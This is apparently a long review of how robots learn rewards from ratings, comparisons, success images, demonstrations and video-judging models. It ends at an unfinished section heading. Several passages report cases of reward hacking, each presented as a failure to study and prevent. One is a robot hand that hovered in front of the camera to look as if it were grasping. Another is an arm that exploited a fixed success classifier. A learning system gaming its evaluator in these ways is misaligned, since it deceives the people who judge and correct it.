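Given a camera image and a series of robot actions, some recent world models generate a video of what would happen. *WorldGym* (2025) notes that such models lack a reward function. An ordinary simulator can compute rewards from the positions of objects, but a generated video contains only pixels. *WorldGym* therefore gives frames of the video and a description of the task to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text), and asks whether the robot succeeded. *World-Gymnast* (2026) does much the same, with a prompt that asks for a score of 0 or 1 and warns that the video may contain artifacts. If a cup jumps in the video, the vision-language model still has to decide whether this is an artifact or a failed grasp.

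Such a score can be wrong because the judge misinterprets the video or because the video shows something that wouldn't happen. Most reported checks measure only the first kind of error. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, and it agreed with the human label on 78. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL, to grade rollout videos for their quality, physical realism and how well they follow the instruction. The model gave the same score as people on 88 percent of more than 5,000 videos. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the world model outputs a reward along with the video, and this reward was right 76 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the task. But people can also be fooled by an imagined video, so agreement with them doesn't show that the real robot would have succeeded.

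In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether several policies succeeded in imagined video rollouts. The resulting success rates correlated at 0.98 with those in the simulator where the policies normally ran, but were consistently higher. Such videos can therefore help to rank policies even though they exaggerate how well the policies work.

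They also used the videos for planning. A policy proposed ten action sequences, the video model generated a video of each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the videos for task success and realism. The simulated robot then executed the sequence with the best score. This raised success rates across the tasks they tried, and more candidates tended to raise them further, but they used only ten scenes per task. The method used ten videos per choice, far fewer than the 20,000 queries in the earlier example, partly because the policy's proposals are much better than random actions.

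In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct measurement of how much is lost by relying on imagined outcomes. They executed five short action sequences from each of 384 starting situations in a simulated benchmark. The best sequence for each situation was the one that scored highest on a hand-weighted formula combining progress, safety and other measures. They then trained scoring models with different inputs.

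| What the scoring model received | How often it picked the best of five |
|---|---|
| First image, instruction and actions | 30% |
| The same, with the imagined film | 33% |
| The same, with a film of the actual execution | 51% |

A random choice would be right about 20 percent of the time. Compared with giving the model no film, the imagined film raised its accuracy by only 3 percentage points, while the real film raised it by 21. The sequences lasted at most 0.4 seconds, so even the real film often showed little difference between candidates. Kong and colleagues had already used a version of Talvitie's remedy by training their scoring model on imagined films paired with actual outcomes. Training this model and a second one that checks its scores took 32,000 such pairs, which are easy to collect in a simulator but would be very hard to collect on a real robot.

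The scoring model made 310 replacements, and 219 of them were worse than the original sequences. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, so the good replacements must have gained more than the bad ones lost. The second model learned to recognise cases where a high score came with a poor real outcome. Accepting a replacement only when it had a clear lead and passed this check cut the number to 111, of which 59 were worse, and average quality stayed the same. Robot policies trained on the resulting sequences succeeded 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent without the extra checks and 73.3 percent with the original sequences.

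Errors build up as an imagined rollout gets longer. *WoVR* (2026) describes imagined rollouts that end in success although the same actions fail in reality. It reduces the problem by starting some rollouts close to the critical moment, such as just before the fingers touch the object, so that the model has less to predict. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an imagined success only if its score is above a threshold, which substantially reduces false positives.

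Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, check each apparent success by generating a second video of the same actions from different random noise. If the judge labels the second video a failure, they discard the rollout. A false success that appears in 3 videos out of 10 then passes only 9 percent of the time, but the check cannot catch one that the model produces every time. With this check, they trained policies on imagined rollouts for tasks that the world model had never seen. On physical robots, these policies had a success rate 21.7 percentage points higher than policies trained only on three demonstrations per task.

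## Learning a reward from human ratings and comparisons

People can usually recognise a good grasp even if they can't write a formula for one. But a robot may need hundreds of attempts to learn a task, and few people would agree to rate them all. In their 2014 experiment with the cardboard box, Daniel and colleagues had a person rate a small share of the robot's grasps, then trained a reward model on those ratings to score the rest.

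### How the robot decides what to ask

It wouldn't work to rate the robot's first few grasps and then leave it to practise. Nearly all of those grasps are bad, so the reward model would never see a good one. Daniel and colleagues instead train the policy and the reward model together, by repeating these steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of rollouts with its current policy (15 grasps in this experiment).
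2. Software reduces each rollout to its outcome features, here the forces at the five fingertips.
3. The program checks whether it needs a rating for any outcome and, if so, asks the person.
4. The reward model predicts a reward for every rollout in the batch.
5. The policy shifts towards the rollouts with high predicted rewards.

The policy can change only a little in the last step. New grasps therefore resemble earlier ones, and the old ratings stay relevant.

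The reward model is a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Goins and colleagues fitted to their grasp metrics. For each outcome o, it gives a predicted reward μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o), which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar outcomes earn similar rewards, and measures similarity by

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−|o − o′|² / 2θ₁²)

Here θ₀ sets how widely rewards vary, and θ₁ sets how far apart two outcomes can be before a rating of one reveals little about the other. The model also assumes that each rating is the person's true opinion plus a random error with variance β. After a single rating R of an outcome o₁, the predictions are

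μ(o) = R × k(o, o₁) / (θ₀² + β)

σ²(o) = θ₀² − k(o, o₁)² / (θ₀² + β)

With more ratings, the same calculation uses matrices. Software estimates θ₀, θ₁ and β from the ratings themselves.

Suppose that the only feature is total force, and that a person has given 800 points to a grasp with a force of 20 newtons. If θ₀ is 500 points, θ₁ is 5 newtons and the typical rating error √β is 100 points, the model predicts the following:

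| Total force (newtons) | Predicted reward μ | Uncertainty σ | σ/√β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 769 | 98 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 710 | 213 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 467 | 402 | 4.0 |
| 35 | 9 | 500 | 5.0 |

The program requests a rating only if σ(o)/√β, the ratio of the model's uncertainty to the error in the person's ratings, exceeds a threshold λ. When the model is already about as precise as the person, another rating adds little information. With λ = 3, the program would request a rating for the grasp at 25 newtons but not for the one at 22.

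To choose which grasp to consider, the program uses an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful it would be to know the reward of each outcome. Daniel and colleagues tried several and chose the probability of improvement, the chance that an outcome is better than the best one rated so far:

PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − best reward so far − ξ) / σ(o))

Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal curve, and ξ is a margin that the designer sets. Suppose the best reward so far is 800 and ξ is 0. A grasp with a predicted reward of 700 and an uncertainty of 200 has a 31 percent chance of beating it, and a grasp with a predicted reward of 400 and an uncertainty of 450 has a 19 percent chance, so the program picks the first. Another acquisition function, expected improvement, also takes into account how large the improvement might be. It is higher for the second grasp, at 46 points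 compared with 40 for the first, because the second grasp's reward could turn out to be much higher. In a simulated reaching task, the probability of improvement led to slightly worse final performance than the other acquisition functions but needed the fewest ratings.

Acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. Normally, the function can be measured at any input. Here the input is a set of fingertip forces, and it isn't known which joint angles, if any, would produce a given set. The program therefore chooses only among outcomes the robot has already produced, and the robot repeats the chosen grasp for the person to rate. After each rating, the program updates the model and chooses again. It stops when its top choice is a grasp the person has already rated, or when the ratio for that choice is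 below λ.

Repeating the attempt is a weak point because the algorithm, as written, pairs the new rating with the forces from the original attempt. If the second attempt goes differently, the model learns from a rating that doesn't match the forces.

### Forty-five ratings for 450 grasps

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of the grasping experiment, each with 150 rollouts in ten batches. The policy set the 15 joints of the hand, and the person rated grasps from −1000 to 1000. The robot learned to hold the box firmly and upright in all three trials, with 6 ratings in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third.

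The third trial needed more ratings because the end joint of the thumb stopped working properly after about 80 rollouts. The hand could no longer produce the forces that had earned good ratings, and its performance dropped. As the policy moved towards a different grip, it produced forces unlike any the person had rated. This raised the reward model's uncertainty above the threshold, so the program requested more ratings, although nobody had programmed it to detect the fault.

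For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward for reaching a set total force across all the fingers. With this reward, the robot could pick up the box reliably by the end of each of the first two trials, and in 10 of 15 grasps at the end of the third, but it didn't keep the box upright. They call this reward naive, and the experiment shows only that a few ratings can beat one simple formula. A more careful formula using the five separate forces might have done better.

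Six ratings were enough to learn a reward with five inputs because the model didn't need to be accurate everywhere. It probably learned little more than that forces like those in the best-rated grasps are good, which is enough to guide a policy that changes in small steps.

This also helps explain why the learned reward transferred to a second object. In one further trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the six ratings from the first box trial. The pestle was 18 centimetres long and similar in size to the box, so although the hand needed different joint angles, it could aim for similar forces. An egg would need gentler forces, but the model would still assign high reward to those that suited a heavy box, possibly with little uncertainty.

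In simulation, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings with a moderate loss in performance, but much higher values prevented the robot from learning the task. The real robot used λ = 3, higher than the values that worked best in simulation. Outcome features seem essential. When the program predicted the reward directly from the 100 numbers that controlled the simulated arm's movement, it hadn't found a good solution after 50 ratings.

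Daniel and colleagues tested the grasping method on one physical robot, in three trials with a box and one with a pestle. They chose the features by hand. They also supplied the ratings themselves, according to a 2015 journal version by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*. Someone who hadn't designed the system might give less consistent ratings.

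The journal version also improves how the robot chooses which ratings to request. A rating wastes the person's time if it makes the reward model more accurate without changing what the robot does next. The new acquisition function calculates the policies that would follow from a rating above the prediction and from one below it. The robot requests the rating only if these policies differ enough from the one it would adopt without it. On a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, this method needed fewer than half as many ratings as the probability-of-improvement acquisition function. A real robot learned the same task in three trials with about eight ratings each.

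### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

Instead of giving a number, a person can watch two rollouts and choose the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 0, the person prefers A with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 1) = 0.88. Rewards of 102 and 100 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

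In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method with neural networks. Their model added up the predicted rewards over clips of one or two seconds and assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Without that assumption, the formula would treat a careless answer about two very different clips as almost impossible, so a single one could distort the model. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons, each taking a person 3 to 5 seconds, were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. Like Daniel and colleagues' threshold, this focused the questions on uncertain cases, but it made the results worse on some tasks.

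Comparisons can also teach behaviour that is awkward to describe. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a much less elegant backflip.

### What an answer can carry

A comparison requires the person to watch two rollouts and provides at most one bit of information, or less when the answer is predictable. If the reward model already expects A to win with probability 0.88, the answer provides about half a bit on average. Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings because a rating can provide more information. They cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging something along one dimension, which corresponds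 to about 3 to 15 distinguishable levels. A scale from −1000 to 1000 has 2,001 whole numbers, far more than people can distinguish, which is one reason to include β in the model.

A comparison also gives no absolute judgment. Someone who sees two bad rollouts can call them equal but can't report that both are bad (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*).

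A less obvious problem is that comparisons can give the wrong spacing between rewards. Suppose a person always prefers an upright box to a tilted one, and a tilted box to a dropped one. Any rewards in that order fit these answers well if the gaps are large enough, so the answers don't determine the spacing. The Bradley-Terry model infers the gaps from inconsistency. If people prefer A to B nine times out of ten, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they prefer B to C only six times out of ten, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The model thus treats how easily people can tell two results apart as a measure of how much the difference matters. But people can easily see that a box is tilted by 20 degrees even if they hardly mind, so the model can overstate how much the tilt matters to them.

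Ratings can directly express how much better one movement is than another, if people use the scale consistently. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate simulated robot movements and let them choose the number of levels. The raters used between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to movements that were about equally good by the task's own reward. Kharyal and colleagues therefore use only the order of the levels. They take one movement from each level and train the reward model to rank them correctly. This makes the method robust to differences in people's scales, but it discards the information about how much better one level is than another.

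Evidence is mixed on whether people find ratings or comparisons easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people found that ratings took less effort. *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, 2018) cites other studies suggesting that comparisons are more reliable and that people prefer them when teaching robots.

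### Learning to grasp from comparisons

Pinsler and colleagues replaced Daniel and colleagues' ratings with comparisons between grasp outcomes and added a second reward model. The first model still predicts reward from the outcome of a grasp. The second predicts reward from the planned motion and the place where the hand will grip the object, so the robot can estimate how good a grasp will be before trying it. This model learns from the first model's predictions, so every rollout gives it a training example, even if nobody has judged that rollout.

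They tested this in simulation with an arm and a five-fingered hand. For each object, the robot chose a type of grasp (pinch, power or medium wrap) and where to apply it. The outcome features were how far the object moved horizontally and vertically, and how much its orientation changed. Each type of grasp started with 12 demonstrations. After 250 rollouts, the average success rate over three runs had risen from 58 to 89 percent.

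However, a program, not a person, generated the preferences in this experiment. It used a known reward formula that combined lifting, change of orientation and the number of contact points, and added random noise with the same bell-shaped distribution that the learning method assumed. The experiment shows that the method can learn from a formula's preferences in simulation, but it didn't test whether a person's comparisons could teach a physical hand to grasp. Pinsler and colleagues recommend larger experiments with human teachers.

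Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based methods published from 2012 to 2024. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on people other than themselves.

### One question about several qualities

A hand might hold the box firmly but tilted in one rollout, and loosely but upright in the next. A person asked only which is better overall must weigh firmness against orientation, and may weigh them differently the next time. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people name the qualities they care about and choose a winner on each. The reward model still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it also takes the name of the quality as an input, so it can give the same rollout a high reward for "speed" and a low one for "carefulness".

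In tests on a real robot arm, the method did 38 percentage points better than the next best method, averaged over four tasks: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, and setting a table. Each method had 20 rollouts per task. In the toast task, the robot might use its fingers in one rollout, which is unhygienic, and drop the toast from the spatula in another. People found it hard to say which rollout was better overall, but could easily answer separate questions about hygiene and dropping. They compared 295 pairs of toast rollouts and used 41 different labels.

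The advantage was much smaller in one of the simulated tasks, where the robot had to put two objects into the right containers. It succeeded 84 percent of the time with separate qualities and 79 percent with overall preferences, a difference well within the uncertainty of the test.

Even with separate questions, someone still has to weigh firmness against orientation. Torne and colleagues' policy takes a target reward for each quality as an input, and someone has to choose those targets when the robot is used. That person can adjust them after seeing what the robot does, without collecting new comparisons or retraining the policy.

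Other recent work gets comparisons from corrections. When a person takes over the controls because the robot is about to make a mistake, the program can treat the person's action as better than the robot's. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses such preferences to guide policy training. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and uses a preference model to steer its actions as it runs. Corrections provide feedback in the situations where the robot needs it, but someone has to watch and be ready to intervene. They also compare only actions, so they may not reveal whether a finished grasp would hold if shaken.

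Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and find that the more trustworthy kinds of judgment tend to require more resources. They regard human judgments as the closest to what the task is meant to achieve, though these can be subjective or inconsistent and are limited by what people can see.

### The hand in front of the camera

People judge a rollout partly by how it looks. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot movements. In some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. People may usefully object to clumsiness that the reward formula ignores, but they may also mistake a failed rollout for a successful one.

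In early work by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from comparisons, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged its attempts on a screen. Dharna and colleagues explain in their 2026 collection of first-hand accounts that the person saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In its original account, OpenAI says the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but it doesn't say how often the robot did this or how well the hand grasped afterwards.

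The trick works because a camera image records direction but not distance. Everything along one line of sight lands on the same point, so a hand well in front of an object can cover it just as a hand around it would. The hand's apparent size is only a weak clue to its distance. If the object is a metre from the camera and the hand is 20 centimetres in front of it, the hand looks 25 percent larger than it would at the object, which is easy to miss in a clip of a second or two. Hovering in the right place is also much easier than grasping, so once people had preferred a few such clips, training would have favoured hovering.

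More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have helped. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers and Daniel and colleagues' β both describe errors that average out over many judgments, but a misleading view produces the same error every time and in every viewer. Asking people about uncertain cases doesn't solve this either. If people consistently approve of the false grasp, several reward models trained on their answers will all reward it, and a Gaussian process's uncertainty about it will shrink, so the program will stop asking about it.

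An automatic judge can also have trouble judging depth. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes methods in which a vision-language model compares two single frames from a simulated robot task, and a reward model learns from the vision-language model's answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. A single frame gives even less evidence of depth than a moving clip.

A second camera removes much of the ambiguity. In *ARC* (2026), a model directs a robot using camera images. Its prompt requires it to judge how far the fingertips are from the object using an outside view, because near and distant objects look almost the same from the wrist. The wrist view then helps confirm that the object is between the fingers.

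Even two good views can't show how firmly the hand is gripping the object, so the person may also need to see the robot lift and shake it before answering.

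## Learning a reward from examples of success

A person can rate or compare grasps only after the robot has made some. For many tasks, it is easier to arrange the finished result by hand, photograph it, and train a reward model on the photographs before the robot moves.

### From photographs to a reward

The reward model in this approach is a success classifier. The designer collects images of the finished task, called positives, and images of anything else, called negatives. A neural network then learns to output the probability that an image is a positive. As the robot practises, its reward for each new camera image is this probability.

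Some methods use the logarithm of the probability as the reward instead. If a movement raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, a reward equal to the probability hardly changes, but the natural logarithm rises from −6.9 to −4.6. This gives the robot a much clearer signal while it is still far from success.

Taking the logarithm also changes what the robot tries to achieve over a whole rollout. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the highest total goes to the rollout most likely to show success in every image. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that a designer often wants success at least once. Suppose the four images of rollout A score 0.5 each, and those of rollout B score 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. The logarithms add up to −2.8 for A and −13.8 for B, so the robot would learn to prefer A. But if the four outcomes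 are independent, the chance of at least one success is 94 percent for A and 99 percent for B. Fu and colleagues derive separate learning rules for success in every image and success at least once.

### How a policy fools a fixed classifier

Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as its reward. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, although the object wasn't on the marker. Such a failure can develop as follows:

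1. The designer photographs the object on the marker and in other places, with the arm in ordinary positions.
2. The network learns features that separate the two sets. One may be the distance between object and marker, but another may be how much red the camera can see.
3. The network also outputs a probability for images unlike any in either set, where nothing in its training has determined what the output should be.
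4. While exploring, the robot happens to put its arm in an odd position that scores 0.2, when most failures score 0.01. The policy shifts towards that position.
5. Similar positions score 0.5 and then 0.9, and the policy follows the rising score until it is close to 1.

Testing the classifier on more of the designer's photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those photographs would show the same ordinary arm positions. The designer could add the odd position to the negative examples, but the robot might then find another. Singh concludes that the negatives would have to cover every part of the space the robot could visit.

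### Using the robot's own images as negatives

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), a method from Fu and colleagues, needs only examples of success from the person and collects the negative examples itself. The robot practises with the current classifier as its reward, and the program adds the states it reaches to the negatives and retrains the classifier. Practice and retraining alternate. If the robot finds an odd arm position that scores 1.0, that position soon appears often among the negatives, and retraining lowers its score.

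This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each network trains against the other's latest version. In VICE, the policy replaces the image generator, and training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's states from the examples.

The classifier has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a given s))

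Here p is the part that the network learns, and π is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log π

The first term is higher for states and actions that resemble success. The second is higher for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it encourages the robot to vary its behaviour.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives each method's average final distance to the goal over five simulated runs, using the version of the reward in which the robot is meant to succeed at every step.

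| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged robot to a goal 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot hardly got closer to its goal. VICE outperformed the true signal on two tasks, probably because the true signal is sparse, while the classifier gives some reward for states that look nearly right. Its advantage on the walking task is uncertain because results with the true signal varied widely between runs.

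### When real successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the robot does as negative, including its successes. An ordinary classifier might train on 100 example images, labeled positive, and 100 of the robot's own, labeled negative. If 10 of the robot's images show successes that look just like the examples, 100 of the 110 success images are labeled positive, so the best output for a success image is 100/110, or 0.91. This falls to 0.67 when half of the robot's images show success, and to 0.5 when all of them do. Failures appear only among the negatives and score close to 0, so the classifier still ranks successes above failures.

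The ranking can go wrong if successes look different from one another. Suppose a robot has to put a book into either of two slots on a shelf. The book is in the left slot in 20 of the 100 examples, but the robot puts it there 80 times out of 100. A book in the left slot then scores 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2 and one in the right slot scores 0.8, although both are equally correct. The reward pushes the robot to match the proportions in the examples.

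*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes a worse problem in a closely related method that learns from demonstrations. As the robot improves, its images show the task done much as it is in the examples, so the classifier may rely on irrelevant features such as lighting to tell them apart. If the person took the example photographs in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, brightness alone separates the two sets perfectly. The classifier then scores every image from the robot close to 0, even those that show success.

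Their remedy is to treat the robot's images as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of them are successes, then

(1 − η) × (average error on failures) = (average error on all the robot's images, counted as failures) − η × (average error on the examples, counted as failures)

The program can thus use the examples to estimate how much error comes from counting real successes as failures, and subtract it. When half of the robot's images show success, this correction raises the best score for a success from 0.67 back to 1. Xu and Denil report large improvements over the uncorrected method on a standard benchmark and two robot manipulation tasks. But the correction needs a value for η, which rises as the robot improves, and it assumes that the robot's successes look like the examples. The correction wouldn't remove the bias against the left slot.

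### Asking a person yes or no

A person can correct the wrong labels directly. In 2019, Singh and coworkers added occasional questions to VICE, in which a person says whether an image shows success. The program uses the classifier's probability estimates to choose the image from the robot's recent experience. The image is relabelled as a positive if the person says yes and stays a negative otherwise. Questions about high-scoring images are especially useful because the answer either corrects a mislabelled success or shows that the robot is exploiting a classifier error.

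The questions also reduced how many examples were needed at the start. Singh writes that VICE alone needs thousands, but the combined method started with about 80 images. A real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in just over an hour, with 25 questions. Putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took under four hours and fewer than 75 questions.

The draping task shows why a picture can specify a goal better than a simple formula. When the robot was rewarded for bringing its gripper close to the final position, it moved there in a straight line, which can't drape the cloth. With the learned reward, it draped the cloth smoothly. In the bookshelf task, the robot usually chose the nearest open slot, so a few images were enough to specify a goal with several correct answers. In all three tasks, however, one picture of the final scene shows whether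 the robot succeeded, whereas a picture can show that a grip is firm only if the robot has already shaken the object.

### Success classifiers on real robots today

Much recent work follows a simpler recipe from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). For each task, a person steers the robot to collect about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images generally reaches more than 95 percent accuracy on test images, and the person may collect more images of the kinds it gets wrong. The robot then practises with a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, while a person watches and takes over when necessary.

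With this method, robots inserted a memory card into a computer in 100 percent of trials after 1.5 hours of training, and fitted a timing belt in 100 percent after 6 hours. Policies that imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded in 29 percent of trials with the memory card and 2 percent with the timing belt.

Human help is a likely reason the robots didn't learn to fool these classifiers, even though the classifiers stay fixed during practice. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and human corrections, which keep steering the policy toward real successes, and the person can interrupt the robot if it starts doing something odd. Singh's robots, by contrast, learned without demonstrations.

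An accuracy of 95 percent can be misleading. If the test set has five failure images for every success image, a classifier that labels every image a failure is already 83 percent accurate. The robot also runs the classifier many times per attempt. With a false positive rate of 1 percent per image, an attempt of 150 images has a 78 percent chance of at least one false success if the errors are independent. Requiring two positive images in a row cuts this to about 1.5 percent under the same assumption. The real benefit is smaller because neighbouring images look alike, so their errors tend to occur together.

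Other projects use the same method with small changes. *HACTS* (2025) used it to teach a robot to close a trash bin, again with 200 positive and about 1,000 negative examples. *PAKT* (2026) trained separate classifiers for four assembly tasks, because success looks different in each, and gave a reward only when the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.85. *AutoEval* (2025) uses success classifiers to evaluate finished policies on robots with little human help.

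A fixed classifier can also fail when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while a robot arm learned to push a piece of candy, and twice while it learned to put away a medicine box. They measured how well the classifier agreed with a person's confirmations of success, on a scale where guessing gives 50 percent. The fixed classifier's agreement fell to about 46 percent on the candy task and 40 percent on the medicine box task. A version that kept learning from the confirmations finished at about 96 and 91 percent.

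In Zhang and colleagues' method, an image becomes a positive example only if a person confirms that it shows success. This prevents the classifier from training on its own false positives, but successes that the person doesn't confirm become negatives, as in VICE. The harm depends on which successes the person misses. Suppose one kind of image shows success 90 percent of the time and the person confirms 50 percent of those successes, while another kind shows success 60 percent of the time and the person confirms 90 percent of them. The classifier learns a score of 0.45 for the first kind and 0.54 for the second, so it ranks the second higher even though it shows success less often. This bias wouldn't show up in the agreement figures, which use the same labels, but the robot's performance also improved. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 percent of candy trials and 73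 percent of medicine-box trials, compared with 70 and 47 percent when the classifier didn't adapt.

Random mistakes in the labels may do only moderate harm. In *PAVE* (2026), reversing 20 percent of the labels on a robot's practice attempts lowered success on a simulated benchmark from 87.0 to 82.7 percent. But *PAVE* warns that systematic errors in rare situations are a different risk, and those are the errors a policy can exploit.

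False positives also tend to do more harm than false negatives. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a system that uses a success detector to decide when to give the robot its next command. Random errors in 10 percent of checks did not hurt performance, but at higher rates false positives hurt it drastically, because the system gave the next command too early. A false negative usually meant only that the system waited for the next check.

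A stricter detector gives fewer false positives but misses more successes. Li and colleagues report that a vision-language model with no training on the task had a false positive rate of 26.1 percent when judging whether a robot had placed a can. A better prompt reduced this to 0 on the same clips, but the model then recognised only 68.8 percent of the real successes, so a robot relying on it would get no reward for almost a third of them.

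Some researchers avoid learned classifiers. In the real-robot experiments of *SLOPE* (2026), a person judged success during each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) counts a grasp as successful when the gripper is closed and the software has detected the object for five steps in a row, or about a sixth of a second. This rule is easy to check, but meeting it is weak evidence that the grip would hold if shaken.

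### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from complete demonstrations instead of final images. It looks for a reward function R that scores the demonstrated behaviour above the alternatives. A common version assumes that, apart from randomness in the physics, a demonstrator produces a rollout τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). It then adjusts R to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

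Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. The exponential formula rules this out if the demonstrations are better than random, but some different rewards still fit equally well. Adding the same constant to every rollout's reward doesn't change the probabilities, and neither does adding a potential-based term when all rollouts start from the same state.

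These ambiguities are harmless because they don't change the best policy, but others do. If a person always carries the box to the mark in a straight line, the demonstrations fit both a reward for reaching the mark and a reward for moving straight. The two rewards lead to different behavior when an obstacle blocks the line, and finding out which is right requires more varied demonstrations.

Demonstrations can also be hard to give. Controlling the 15 joints of a robot hand to lift a box takes skill, but anyone can place the box in the hand and take a picture. Fu and colleagues point out that an example of success, unlike a demonstration, only has to show the result and not how to reach it. The robot can then find its own method, which may be better than the person's. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. A policy trained to imitate human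 demonstrations succeeded 8 percent of the time, while one also trained through practice with a success reward succeeded 100 percent of the time.

### Rewards from videos of people

Huge numbers of existing videos show people handling objects. They don't include robot actions, but they show how scenes change as a person completes a task. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) used 220,847 short clips of people doing things such as pushing a computer mouse or moving a book. One version of their model learned to predict how much time passes between one frame of a clip and a later one. A second version learned to give similar representations to frames that occurred at nearly the same time.

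Given a picture of the goal, the predicted distance d(s, g) becomes a reward for the robot:

r = −max(0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g)) / T

Here s′ is the image after the robot's action. People in the videos often pause after finishing, so the model may predict a positive distance even at the goal. The formula subtracts d(g, g) to correct for this. T keeps this reward small compared with the reward of 1 for completing the task.

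The time predictions were off by about 1.5 seconds on average, although the clips lasted only about 4 seconds. But the robot mainly needs the predictions to rank states in the right order. If every prediction were double the true time, moving to the state with the shortest predicted time would still be the right choice.

In simulation, adding the learned reward to the sparse success reward sped up training. With the success reward alone, the robot needed 10 times as much practice to push a puck to its goal and more than 18 times as much to open a drawer. Opening the drawer also required an intermediate goal picture with the gripper at the handle. The learned reward was enough by itself for closing a drawer, which is an easier task.

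Without the success reward, the pushing policy quickly learned to match the arm's position in the goal picture, but it ignored the puck. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that a model can easily rely too much on the arm, because its position predicts well how much time is left. In a video of a competent person, the hand and the object reach their final positions together, but a robot can move its arm to the final position without bringing the object along.

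They also tried to pick the best model by scoring each one on videos of people held out from training. Those scores didn't predict how well a robot would learn from the model, so they had to train robots with each model to compare them.

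## General reward models that score robot videos

Luo and colleagues train a new success classifier for every task. This takes a person only a few minutes, but a robot with a hundred tasks needs a hundred classifiers. A general reward model uses one network for many tasks. It takes an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and a video of the robot's attempt, and returns a score. Most developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned what cups and plates look like from huge numbers of images and texts, and train it further on videos of robots. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 methods that use pretrained models to evaluate robots.

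### From a video to a number

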